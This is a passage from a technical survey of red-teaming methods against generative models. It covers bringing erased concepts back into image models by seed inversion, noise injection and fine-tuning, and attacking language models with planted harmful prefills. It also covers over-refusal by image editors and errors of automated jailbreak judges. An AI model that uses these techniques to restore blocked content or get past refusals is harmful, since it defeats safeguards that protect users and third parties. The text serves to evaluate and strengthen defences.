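In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture that showed the erased concept and had each altered model fill it in. The classifier detected the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, compared with 78% for the original model. These results are harder to interpret because the classifier classified the whole picture, including the part that inpainting leaves fixed.

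Their other measure uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare only the filled region with the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, and the altered ones scored between 22.7 (STEREO) and 26.9 (UCE). The task vector model scored 25.9 and filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned words.

Small differences in this score probably mean little. The researchers say gradient ascent filled in hardly anything meaningful, yet it scored slightly higher than ESD-u. A model could also extend brush strokes or brickwork from the surrounding picture even if it encoded nothing about Van Gogh or churches.

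### Finding a seed for an erased picture

With a deterministic sampler, the seed, prompt and model determine the picture. A technique called inversion estimates the seed for a given picture by running the denoising steps backwards. Someone can then plant that seed, so the model starts from what looks like ordinary noise.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used models altered by nine erasure methods to invert pictures of six erased concepts, including churches, parachutes and nudity, into seeds. They also gave each model the picture's caption. The models redrew the pictures closely from the recovered seeds. For each of the selected pictures, they found at least ten seeds that were far apart but led to nearly the same result, so blocking one seed per picture would not be enough to erase a concept.

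They also checked whether these seeds were plausible as random noise. For each model, they measured how far the likelihoods of the seeds were from those of real noise, and compared the distance for erased pictures with the distance for everyday photographs as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means both groups were equally far from real noise. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many erased models had a ratio similar to the original model's.

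A high likelihood doesn't mean that a user might draw such a seed by chance. For normally distributed noise, the likelihood depends only on the seed's overall length:

−log likelihood = constant + ‖seed‖² / 2

The check therefore shows that a recovered seed has about the right length, but not that its values are arranged at random. An all-zero seed has the highest likelihood, yet Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it produced a poor image.

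### Does the seed just carry the picture?

A recovered seed might work because the model can still draw churches, or because inversion hid the picture in the seed, where almost any model could recover it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests for erased models, assumes the second, stating that a recovered seed "inherently preserves concept-related information". It tests whether an erased model brings the concept back from such a seed. In one version, the seed comes from a different model that has not had the concept erased. Success would show that the erased model follows a planted seed, but not that it has retained the concept.

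As a control, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which they had erased churches. No model should have learned to draw that scrambled picture, so a good reconstruction would suggest that the information needed to rebuild it was in the seed.

The reconstruction of the scrambled church was much worse than for normal pictures, with a match of 15 decibels compared with averages of at least 25 (higher is closer). Its seed was also less plausible. A random seed of this size has a negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The normal church's seed was at 23,050, roughly two standard deviations away, and the scrambled church's was at 23,890, roughly seven away.

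Yet some of the scrambled picture survived. When the researchers put the reconstructed patches back in order, the result's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original picture's, but a classifier no longer recognised a church. A seed can therefore carry part of a picture that the model has not learned, though a single example can't show how much this contributes in general.

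### A network with no training

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a stricter control, using a network with random weights that had learned nothing about any picture. The researchers used this network to invert 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 50 in the style of Van Gogh, then regenerated them from the recovered seeds. A face classifier recognised Taylor Swift in 86% of the results, and a style classifier recognised Van Gogh in 48%. The recognisable content must have come from the seeds, so a successful reconstruction doesn't by itself show that an erased model has kept the concept.

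The likely reason is that each backward step multiplies the current picture by a number slightly below 1 and adds a multiple of the network's noise estimate. If an untrained network's estimate is small, the final "seed" is mostly a faint copy of the picture, and generation scales it back up.

Xiang and colleagues therefore changed the inversion so that each stage has about as much noise as it should. In a picture made up of D values, the expected squared length of the noised version is:

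expected ‖x_t‖² = a² × ‖x₀‖² + (1 − a²) × D

A faint copy has a much smaller squared length than random noise, so TINA+ penalises any stage whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. It also replaces the first tenth of the inversion with real random noise. With these changes, the classifiers recognised nothing in the untrained network's pictures for either set.

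The researchers then ran TINA+ without a prompt on models with erased concepts. The table compares its average success across eight erasure methods with that of UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt attack with the highest average success among those they tested.

| Erased concept | Prompt attack, average | TINA+, average | Prompt attack on STEREO | TINA+ on STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57% | 92% | 25% | 97% |
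| Van Gogh's style | 47% | 67% | 0% | 46% |
| Church | 50% | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 39% | 79% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 57% | 89% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench (a fish) | 32% | 75% | 2% | 66% |

TINA+ was much more successful even against STEREO, which trains models to resist adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn, which also trains against such prompts, did no better at resisting TINA+, which brought back nudity 92% of the time, compared with 23% for the prompt attack. TINA+ also restored parachutes in 42 of 50 attempts on PixArt, an image model with a different architecture.

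These results are better evidence of retained knowledge than ordinary inversion provides, but the control is weak because an untrained network can't draw anything from realistic noise and was almost bound to fail. A better comparison would be a network trained on ordinary pictures without any churches, which might still redraw a church from what it had learned about walls, windows and roofs. The length check also reduces each stage to a single number, so the pattern of the noise could still contain part of the picture.

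Another test by Lu and colleagues avoids this problem by supplying no picture. They gave erased models ordinary prompts but added extra noise after each denoising step, so that generation could move further from its usual path. They made several attempts and kept the picture CLIP rated closest to the concept. The concept returned in 22% to 31% of cases for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, in 13% for RECE and in 11% for task vectors.

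After those five methods, the model still had some ability to draw the concept. The rates were only 1% for STEREO and 3% for gradient ascent, so the case that a model retains the concept after STEREO depends more on recovered seeds and half-finished images.

TINA+ is more useful as a test than as an attack, because the attacker must already have the picture the model is meant to produce. Xiang and colleagues conclude that future erasure methods should change the model's internal visual representations as well as the link from text to picture. The damage from gradient ascent shows how hard it is to do this without harming unrelated concepts.

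### Bringing concepts back by retraining

Some researchers test erasure by changing the model's weights again. Liu and Zhang (2025) found in *Erased or Dormant?* that a little fine-tuning often restored concepts that UCE or ESD had erased, with good visual quality. One of their methods reverses ESD's training. Another uses DreamBooth, which links a rare word to a few example pictures.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, extended this approach to several erased concepts at once. Training on one concept can interfere with another because they share the same weights. LURE therefore adds a penalty when the model's noise predictions for different concepts overlap:

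overlap = |⟨v₁, v₂⟩| / (‖v₁‖ × ‖v₂‖)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the noise predictions for two concepts, and their overlap is zero if they are at right angles. Another check during generation is meant to keep each picture close to the intended concept.

Retraining is weaker evidence that the concept was still there, because the example pictures can also teach it from scratch. People normally use DreamBooth to teach a model new subjects, such as their own dog. To show that a concept was only dormant, researchers would need to show that the erased model relearns it faster than a model that never knew it. Tests with planted pictures and seeds avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged.

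The distinction may matter less to someone who releases an open-weight model. Users can fine-tune the model, and if a few pictures are enough to restore an erased concept, erasure offers little protection against a determined user, whether or not the model had retained the concept.

### Image editors and unsafe pictures

Most people who give a picture to a commercial service want an edit, such as better lighting or a tighter crop. The service receives the picture as an input alongside the instruction, so the picture is planted content only in a loose sense. But as with a planted partial output, the service can continue what is already there or override it, and it can also refuse the request.

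Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how editing systems make this decision. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures, covering 11 kinds of risk, with nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as improving the image quality. Three asked the system to reduce the risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked for something harmful, such as adding unsafe elements.

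The table shows how often two of the systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, refused.

| Instruction | Gemini, safe picture | Gemini, unsafe picture | GPT, safe picture | GPT, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Reduces the risk | 11.2% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | 86.9% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The instruction affected refusals far more than the picture did. When the instruction was harmful, the refusal rate was almost the same for safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was neutral, both systems edited more than three quarters of the unsafe pictures. They also refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, a form of over-refusal.

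The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. GPT refused every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed 33% of requests that used another, although a moderation tool gave both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that certain keywords trigger a refusal.

Pictures generally had little effect on whether models allowed an edit, but sexual content was the main exception. Across all instructions, GPT allowed 60% of edits to safe pictures in this category but only 15% of edits to unsafe ones. For hateful content, it allowed 66% of edits to safe pictures and 68% of edits to unsafe ones. Services have used automatic detectors for sexual images for years, while whether an image is hateful depends more on context.

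The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen image editor, through the company's interface and on their own computers. The local version never refused a request. The hosted version blocked 12% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures by returning an error, so this protection apparently came from the service, not the model.

Yang and colleagues count refusing a neutral edit to an unsafe image as desirable, but acknowledge that this is debatable. Brightening a violent news photograph creates no new violence, while sharpening an abusive image could help someone spread it. The researchers recorded only whether each system returned an edited picture, not what the picture showed, so an allowed edit could have removed the unsafe content, kept it or made it worse.

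## How to measure whether a model overrides planted content

An evaluator who knows only that an image editor returned a picture doesn't know what happened to the unsafe content in it. Attack success rates for text are often incomplete in a similar way. They may not separate the harmful answers that planted text caused from those the model would have given anyway, and they don't measure how often the model also abandons good material. An evaluator can address both problems with two rates.

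### Two rates from one test

The test has five steps:

1. Send the model harmful requests with nothing planted, and keep those it answers safely.
2. For each of these, plant the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue.
3. Judge only what the model adds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at several depths k.
5. Plant correct beginnings of answers to harmless requests, and count how often the model abandons them.

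The override rate R(k) is the share of cases that still end safe after k planted tokens, counting only cases that end safe without planting. The needless override rate N(k) is the share of good k-token prefixes that the model abandons.

Suppose that a model normally refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests. After 25 planted tokens, 49 of those 98 still end safe. The model also drops 6 of 100 good prefixes of the same length. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

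R(25) = 49 / 98 = 50%

N(25) = 6 / 100 = 6%

This pair of rates combines existing practices but is not a standard. Wang and colleagues likewise established what each model chose before they planted anything in their test of harmless preferences. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools, runs each task with and without an inserted fault and scores recovery only if the run without the fault succeeds.

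Neither rate is enough to judge a model by itself, because a model that ignores all planted text has an R of 100% but also an N of 100%, and one that continues everything has 0% for both. Even a low N can mean many mistaken overrides, because most prefills are harmless. If 1 in 1,000 prefills on a service were harmful, the model in the example would override 500 harmful prefills and about 60,000 harmless ones in every million.

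The prefill attack rate in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* is a model's compliance rate after a prefill minus its normal compliance rate, so two models can have the same rate but keep different shares of their refusals. Suppose model A complies with 40 of 100 requests normally and all 100 after a prefill, while model B complies with none normally and 60 after a prefill. Both have a prefill attack rate of 60 percentage points. But R is 0% for model A, which lost all its refusals, and 40% for model B, which kept 40 of 100.

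One method in that paper trains a model to reply to a prefilled request as it would without the prefill, and it reduced the prefill attack rate to zero. A result like this should be reported with N(k), because a model that has learned to disregard harmful prefills might also disregard a developer's half-written JSON.

### Choosing the requests and the good prefixes

Step 1 works only if the requests are harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Step 1 removes such a question if the model answers it normally. But if the model wrongly refuses it, the question stays in the test, and a harmless answer after a planted opening could count as a failure to override.

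Step 1 also leaves each model with a different set of requests. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests keeps an easier set than a model that refuses nearly everything. Wang and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable between models for this reason. To rank models, an evaluator should also report R(k) on the requests that all of them answered safely.

The good prefixes should resemble the harmful ones. If every harmful prefix begins with "Sure, here is how to" and no good one does, a model can score well just by reacting to the phrase. A better set would also use that opening in answers to harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Correct partial solutions to mathematics problems are also useful, because the evaluator can check the final answer. A model that pauses to check its work and then carries on has still continued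 the prefix.

Existing tests of over-refusal usually don't measure whether a model overrides planted content. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, ran Any-Depth Alignment on harmless requests without planting any text. Their test measures how often the defence stops ordinary replies, but a model could pass it and still discard a developer's prefill.

### Plotting the rates against depth

Testing only one value of k can mislead, so an evaluator should plot both rates against depth. Zhang and colleagues did this for refusals at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On AdvBench, 25 planted tokens lowered the refusal rates of models without extra defences from about 100% to below 10%. A test that started at 100 tokens would have missed where the drop happened.

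The curve should start at k = 0, with a fresh set of replies to the requests kept in step 1, because a model will give harmful answers to some requests it refused the first time. If R(0) is 95%, planting didn't cause that five-point drop from 100%. Trying each request several times in step 1 would reduce the problem, much as Wang and colleagues' seven wordings per question did.

Token counts alone don't describe a prefix well. The first 25 tokens may contain only an agreement and a title, while the first 500 may include half the instructions. *J-Anchor* therefore reports its fixed and deep prefills separately. In a diffusion language model, the evaluator also has to record where the planted tokens are and how much of the reply they fill.

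Small samples make the curve uncertain. With 49 safe endings out of 98, the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 40% to 60%. With 6 abandoned prefixes out of 100, the interval for N runs from about 3% to 12%. A difference of a few percentage points between two depths could easily be due to chance.

### Refusal phrases and late recovery

The easiest way to score a reply is to search for standard refusal phrases, as Zhang and colleagues did in the 50 tokens after the planted text. This is fast and simple to repeat, but it can miss some refusals and count other replies as refusals when they aren't.

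*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents that detergent can be deadly. The reply contained no stock refusal phrase, so a check for such phrases would count the attack as successful. The paper's check also counted every incoherent reply as a success.

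A short window can also end before the model refuses. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that break off mid-sentence. Models tended to finish the harmful sentence before refusing, and telling them not to end it delayed the refusal further. Prefills often stop mid-sentence too, so a 50-token window may miss the refusal. A model can also refuse within 50 tokens and then return to the harmful answer, in which case a short window would wrongly count the response as an override.

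Judging the whole answer avoids these problems, but the evaluator must decide how to count a refusal that follows harmful text. A rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) records two things separately:

- whether the reply had begun to give what the user asked for before it refused (a bare "Sure" doesn't count)
- how much of the request the whole reply fulfils: none, a safer alternative, part or all

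With this information, an evaluator can report two versions of R(k). Suppose that in 12 of the 49 replies that ended safely, the model gave some harmful detail first. The lenient rate counts all 49 and is still 50%, but the strict rate excludes those 12 and is 37/98, or 38%. The strict rate is a better measure of protection when someone can read the text as it appears, while the lenient rate shows more about whether the model can change course.

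This choice matters a great deal for reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues counted refusals after harmful reasoning as successful attacks, whereas the lenient rate would count them as overrides.

A reply can also be on topic without containing usable harmful content. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested harmful requests written in unfamiliar scripts and found 548 on-topic replies among 12,000. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of them. Counting every on-topic reply as harmful would have made the total nearly five times as high.

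### Keeping planted text out of the score

A judge that is given the planted text may label a reply harmful because of words the attacker wrote. This risk grows with the number of planted tokens, k, since at 500 tokens the attacker may have supplied most of the harmful content. Struppek and colleagues hid the planted text from their judge.

A continuation can be hard to judge without the planted text before it. If the planted text ends with "then heat the mixture to", the model may add only a temperature and a duration. A judge reading those alone could easily miss the harm. One solution is to show the judge the full text, mark where the model's words begin, and ask what those words add.

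To check that the judge scores only the model's own words, the evaluator can give the judge some planted openings followed by a clear refusal and others with no continuation. If the judge reports harm in either case, it is scoring the planted text. Evaluations of diffusion language models need the same check, although the model's words may come before, between and after the planted ones.

### Errors in automated judges

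Most studies use another model as the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four such judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge identified. The last column shows how often the judge changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "harmless" after Gao added a refusal sentence before the same text.

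| Judge | Precision | Recall | Changed by a refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 84% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 88% |

The first judge was trained to classify harmful replies, while the other three are small general models given a short instruction. Gao didn't tune that instruction, which may explain some of the low recall. The bottom two rates in the last column are based on only 47 and 16 replies.

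A judge's sensitivity to refusal sentences is a particular problem for planted content. When an attacker inserts harmful text into a refusal, the reply starts with an apology and then gives instructions, much like Gao's altered replies. A general model used as the judge could score many of these replies as safe, which would make R(k) look too high.

Larger judge models also make mistakes. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), GPT-5's estimate of one attack's success rate was 25 percentage points above the human raters' figure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 15 points above. The comparison used only 20 replies, so each reply changes the rate by five points.

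Davis and colleagues found that the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which of three small models judged it. But each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the gap reflects differences between the runs as well as between the judges.

They propose a more careful procedure in which one model reads only the reply and writes the request it would answer, leaving out anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. Another model writes five similar requests as decoys. The attack counts as successful only if the reconstructed request matches the original better than the decoy in most comparisons. This reduced the gap for that attack to 12 points, but it also missed many harmful answers, especially incomplete ones. In a test of planted content, the evaluator would have to remove the planted words first, since an opening that names the request could reveal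 it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on replies to attacks. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already called harmful. This excluded the many plain refusals that judges get right, so the result describes accuracy on flagged replies, not on a whole test. None of the attacks used a prefill.

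Adding judges is of limited help because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. *ShallowDefend* found only moderate agreement between judges on individual replies, but its method still came out ahead under all six. Rankings may therefore be more stable than percentages.

### Correcting for judge errors

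If α is the true share of harmful replies, the share that a judge reports is on average:

reported share = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it labels 46% of one model's replies harmful and 60% of the other's.

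This happens if TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second. Measured this way, R would be 54% for one and 40% for the other, although both should be 50%. The evaluator can recover the true share by having people label a sample of each model's replies and solving for α:

α = (reported share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first model, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%. The sample must include replies that the judge labeled safe, because otherwise there is no way to estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed.

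Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful replies the judge missed. For a judge like Qwen2.5-7B, which missed 83% of the harmful replies, the correction would lower a figure that was already far too low.

### Best strategy, any strategy and repeated tries

An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Struppek and colleagues rescale the judge's score to h(r, a, v), which runs from 0 to 1 for request r, prefill strategy a and variant v. A strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five variants scores at least 0.8:

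success(r, a) = 1 if h(r, a, v) ≥ 0.8 for at least one v, and 0 otherwise

With n requests, the two rates are:

best-strategy rate = max over a of [(1/n) × Σ over r of success(r, a)]

any-strategy rate = (1/n) × Σ over r of [max over a of success(r, a)]

The attacker must use one strategy for all the requests in the first formula, but can use a different one for each in the second. Suppose there are four requests and two strategies. One strategy works on the first and second requests, and the other works on the second and third. The best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 75%.

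Repeated tries can make a small risk look large. If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in m tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

An outcome with a 2% chance per try has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 5 tries and a 90% chance in 115. The same calculation applies to R(k). If the model overrides a prefix half the time, five tries all end safely only about 3% of the time.

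Real tries are often far from independent in this sense, because some requests succeed much more often than others. An average of 2% per try could mean that every request has a 2% chance, or that 2 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, the rate stays at 2% however often the attacker tries. Kimi-K2-Thinking without prefills was closer to the second case. Its success rate was 8% in the best group of five tries and 9% over all 115. If every request had had the same chance, the rate over all 115 would have been about 85%.

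Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that compared success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for a method that varies the model's sampling settings, because GCG got one reply per request and the other method got 392. In their test, asking Llama-2-7B-Chat the same questions 50 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, succeeded on 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Struppek and colleagues' 115 tries without a prefill provide the comparison such studies lack.

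Temperature affects the results even with one try per request. At Kwon's higher temperature, the model still refused every ordinary request and none of the prefilled ones, but adding the harm direction restored 21% of refusals, down from 50%. Evaluators should therefore test a defence at the settings people use.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of safe replies harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 69% of requests after 115 independent tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for precision. The paper recommends collecting several apparently harmful replies per request instead of stopping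 at the first.

### Natural and foreign-sounding prefixes

R(k) can also depend on who wrote the planted text. Long harmful answers usually come from another model, and some models can detect a style that differs from their own. An evaluator therefore can't assume that these models would respond to their own mistakes as they do to planted text.

Researchers can get more natural prefixes in several ways, each with drawbacks. They can sample the model many times and keep its rare harmful replies. The model wrote these itself, but this method only works for requests it sometimes answers. A copy of the model modified not to refuse can cover every request, though the change may also alter its style. Researchers can also instruct the model to write the text, as in Wang and colleagues' test, where another model then checked that each passage pointed in the intended direction.

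The most informative test would use both natural and foreign prefixes for the same requests, at the same depths and with similar content. If R(k) is much higher for foreign prefixes, the model is probably reacting partly to style, and the result is weaker evidence of how it would recover from its own errors. The good prefixes need the same split, because a model that abandons correct text only when another model wrote it would have a low N(k) in a test that used only its own text.

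### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of prefixes shows how a defence handles known attacks. *ShallowDefend*, for instance, replays fixed conversations and doesn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, leaving that for later work. Small adaptations can change the result completely, as happened with the opening that imitated GPT-OSS-120B's own safety assessment.

A fair test measures an attack on different requests from the ones used to develop it. Struppek and colleagues did this by studying replies to borderline requests outside the test set to design their tailored openings. Researchers should also report how many tries the attacker had and what the attacker could control, because a test where the attacker can only supply a prefill differs from one where they can block a reset token or switch off a probe.

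If the attacker uses a judge to improve the attack, a different judge should score the final result. Otherwise the attack may succeed by finding replies that the first judge scores incorrectly.

The defence also needs to stay the same for both rates. A stricter threshold usually raises both R and N, so a developer could make a defence look better by measuring R at a strict setting and N at a lenient one. J-Anchor's developers calibrated the scores on 500 harmless prompts and their replies, and fixed the calibration before testing any attacks.

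### Comparing text and images

The same two rates work for image models, with completed denoising steps in place of planted tokens. To test concept erasure, an evaluator would choose prompts for which the altered model no longer produces the erased concept, give it partly denoised images of that concept from the original model, and count how often the finished image lacks the concept. To measure N, the evaluator would give the altered model partly denoised images of unrelated subjects and count how many it spoils.

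Scoring only what the model adds is harder with an image model. In inpainting, the evaluator can crop the result to the filled region, but a half-finished picture has no such boundary because every step can change the whole image. The best available comparison is with the original model's completions of the same picture. In Lu and colleagues' test, a classifier recognised the concept in only 78% of those completions, so a missing concept doesn't always mean that the altered model overrode it.

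An evaluator can compare text and image models by how quickly R falls with depth, how much N rises when a defence raises R, and whether methods that resist harmful prompts also resist planted content. The percentages themselves aren't comparable, because there is no basis for equating 25 tokens with 5 denoising steps, and a text judge and an image classifier make different mistakes.

To compare the levels as well, an evaluator could choose depths that affect unprotected models similarly. For example, these could be the number of tokens after which an undefended chat model continues 90% of harmful prefixes, and the number of steps after which an unaltered image model completes 90% of the planted pictures. Nobody has established such a scale, and it would still depend on the reference models.
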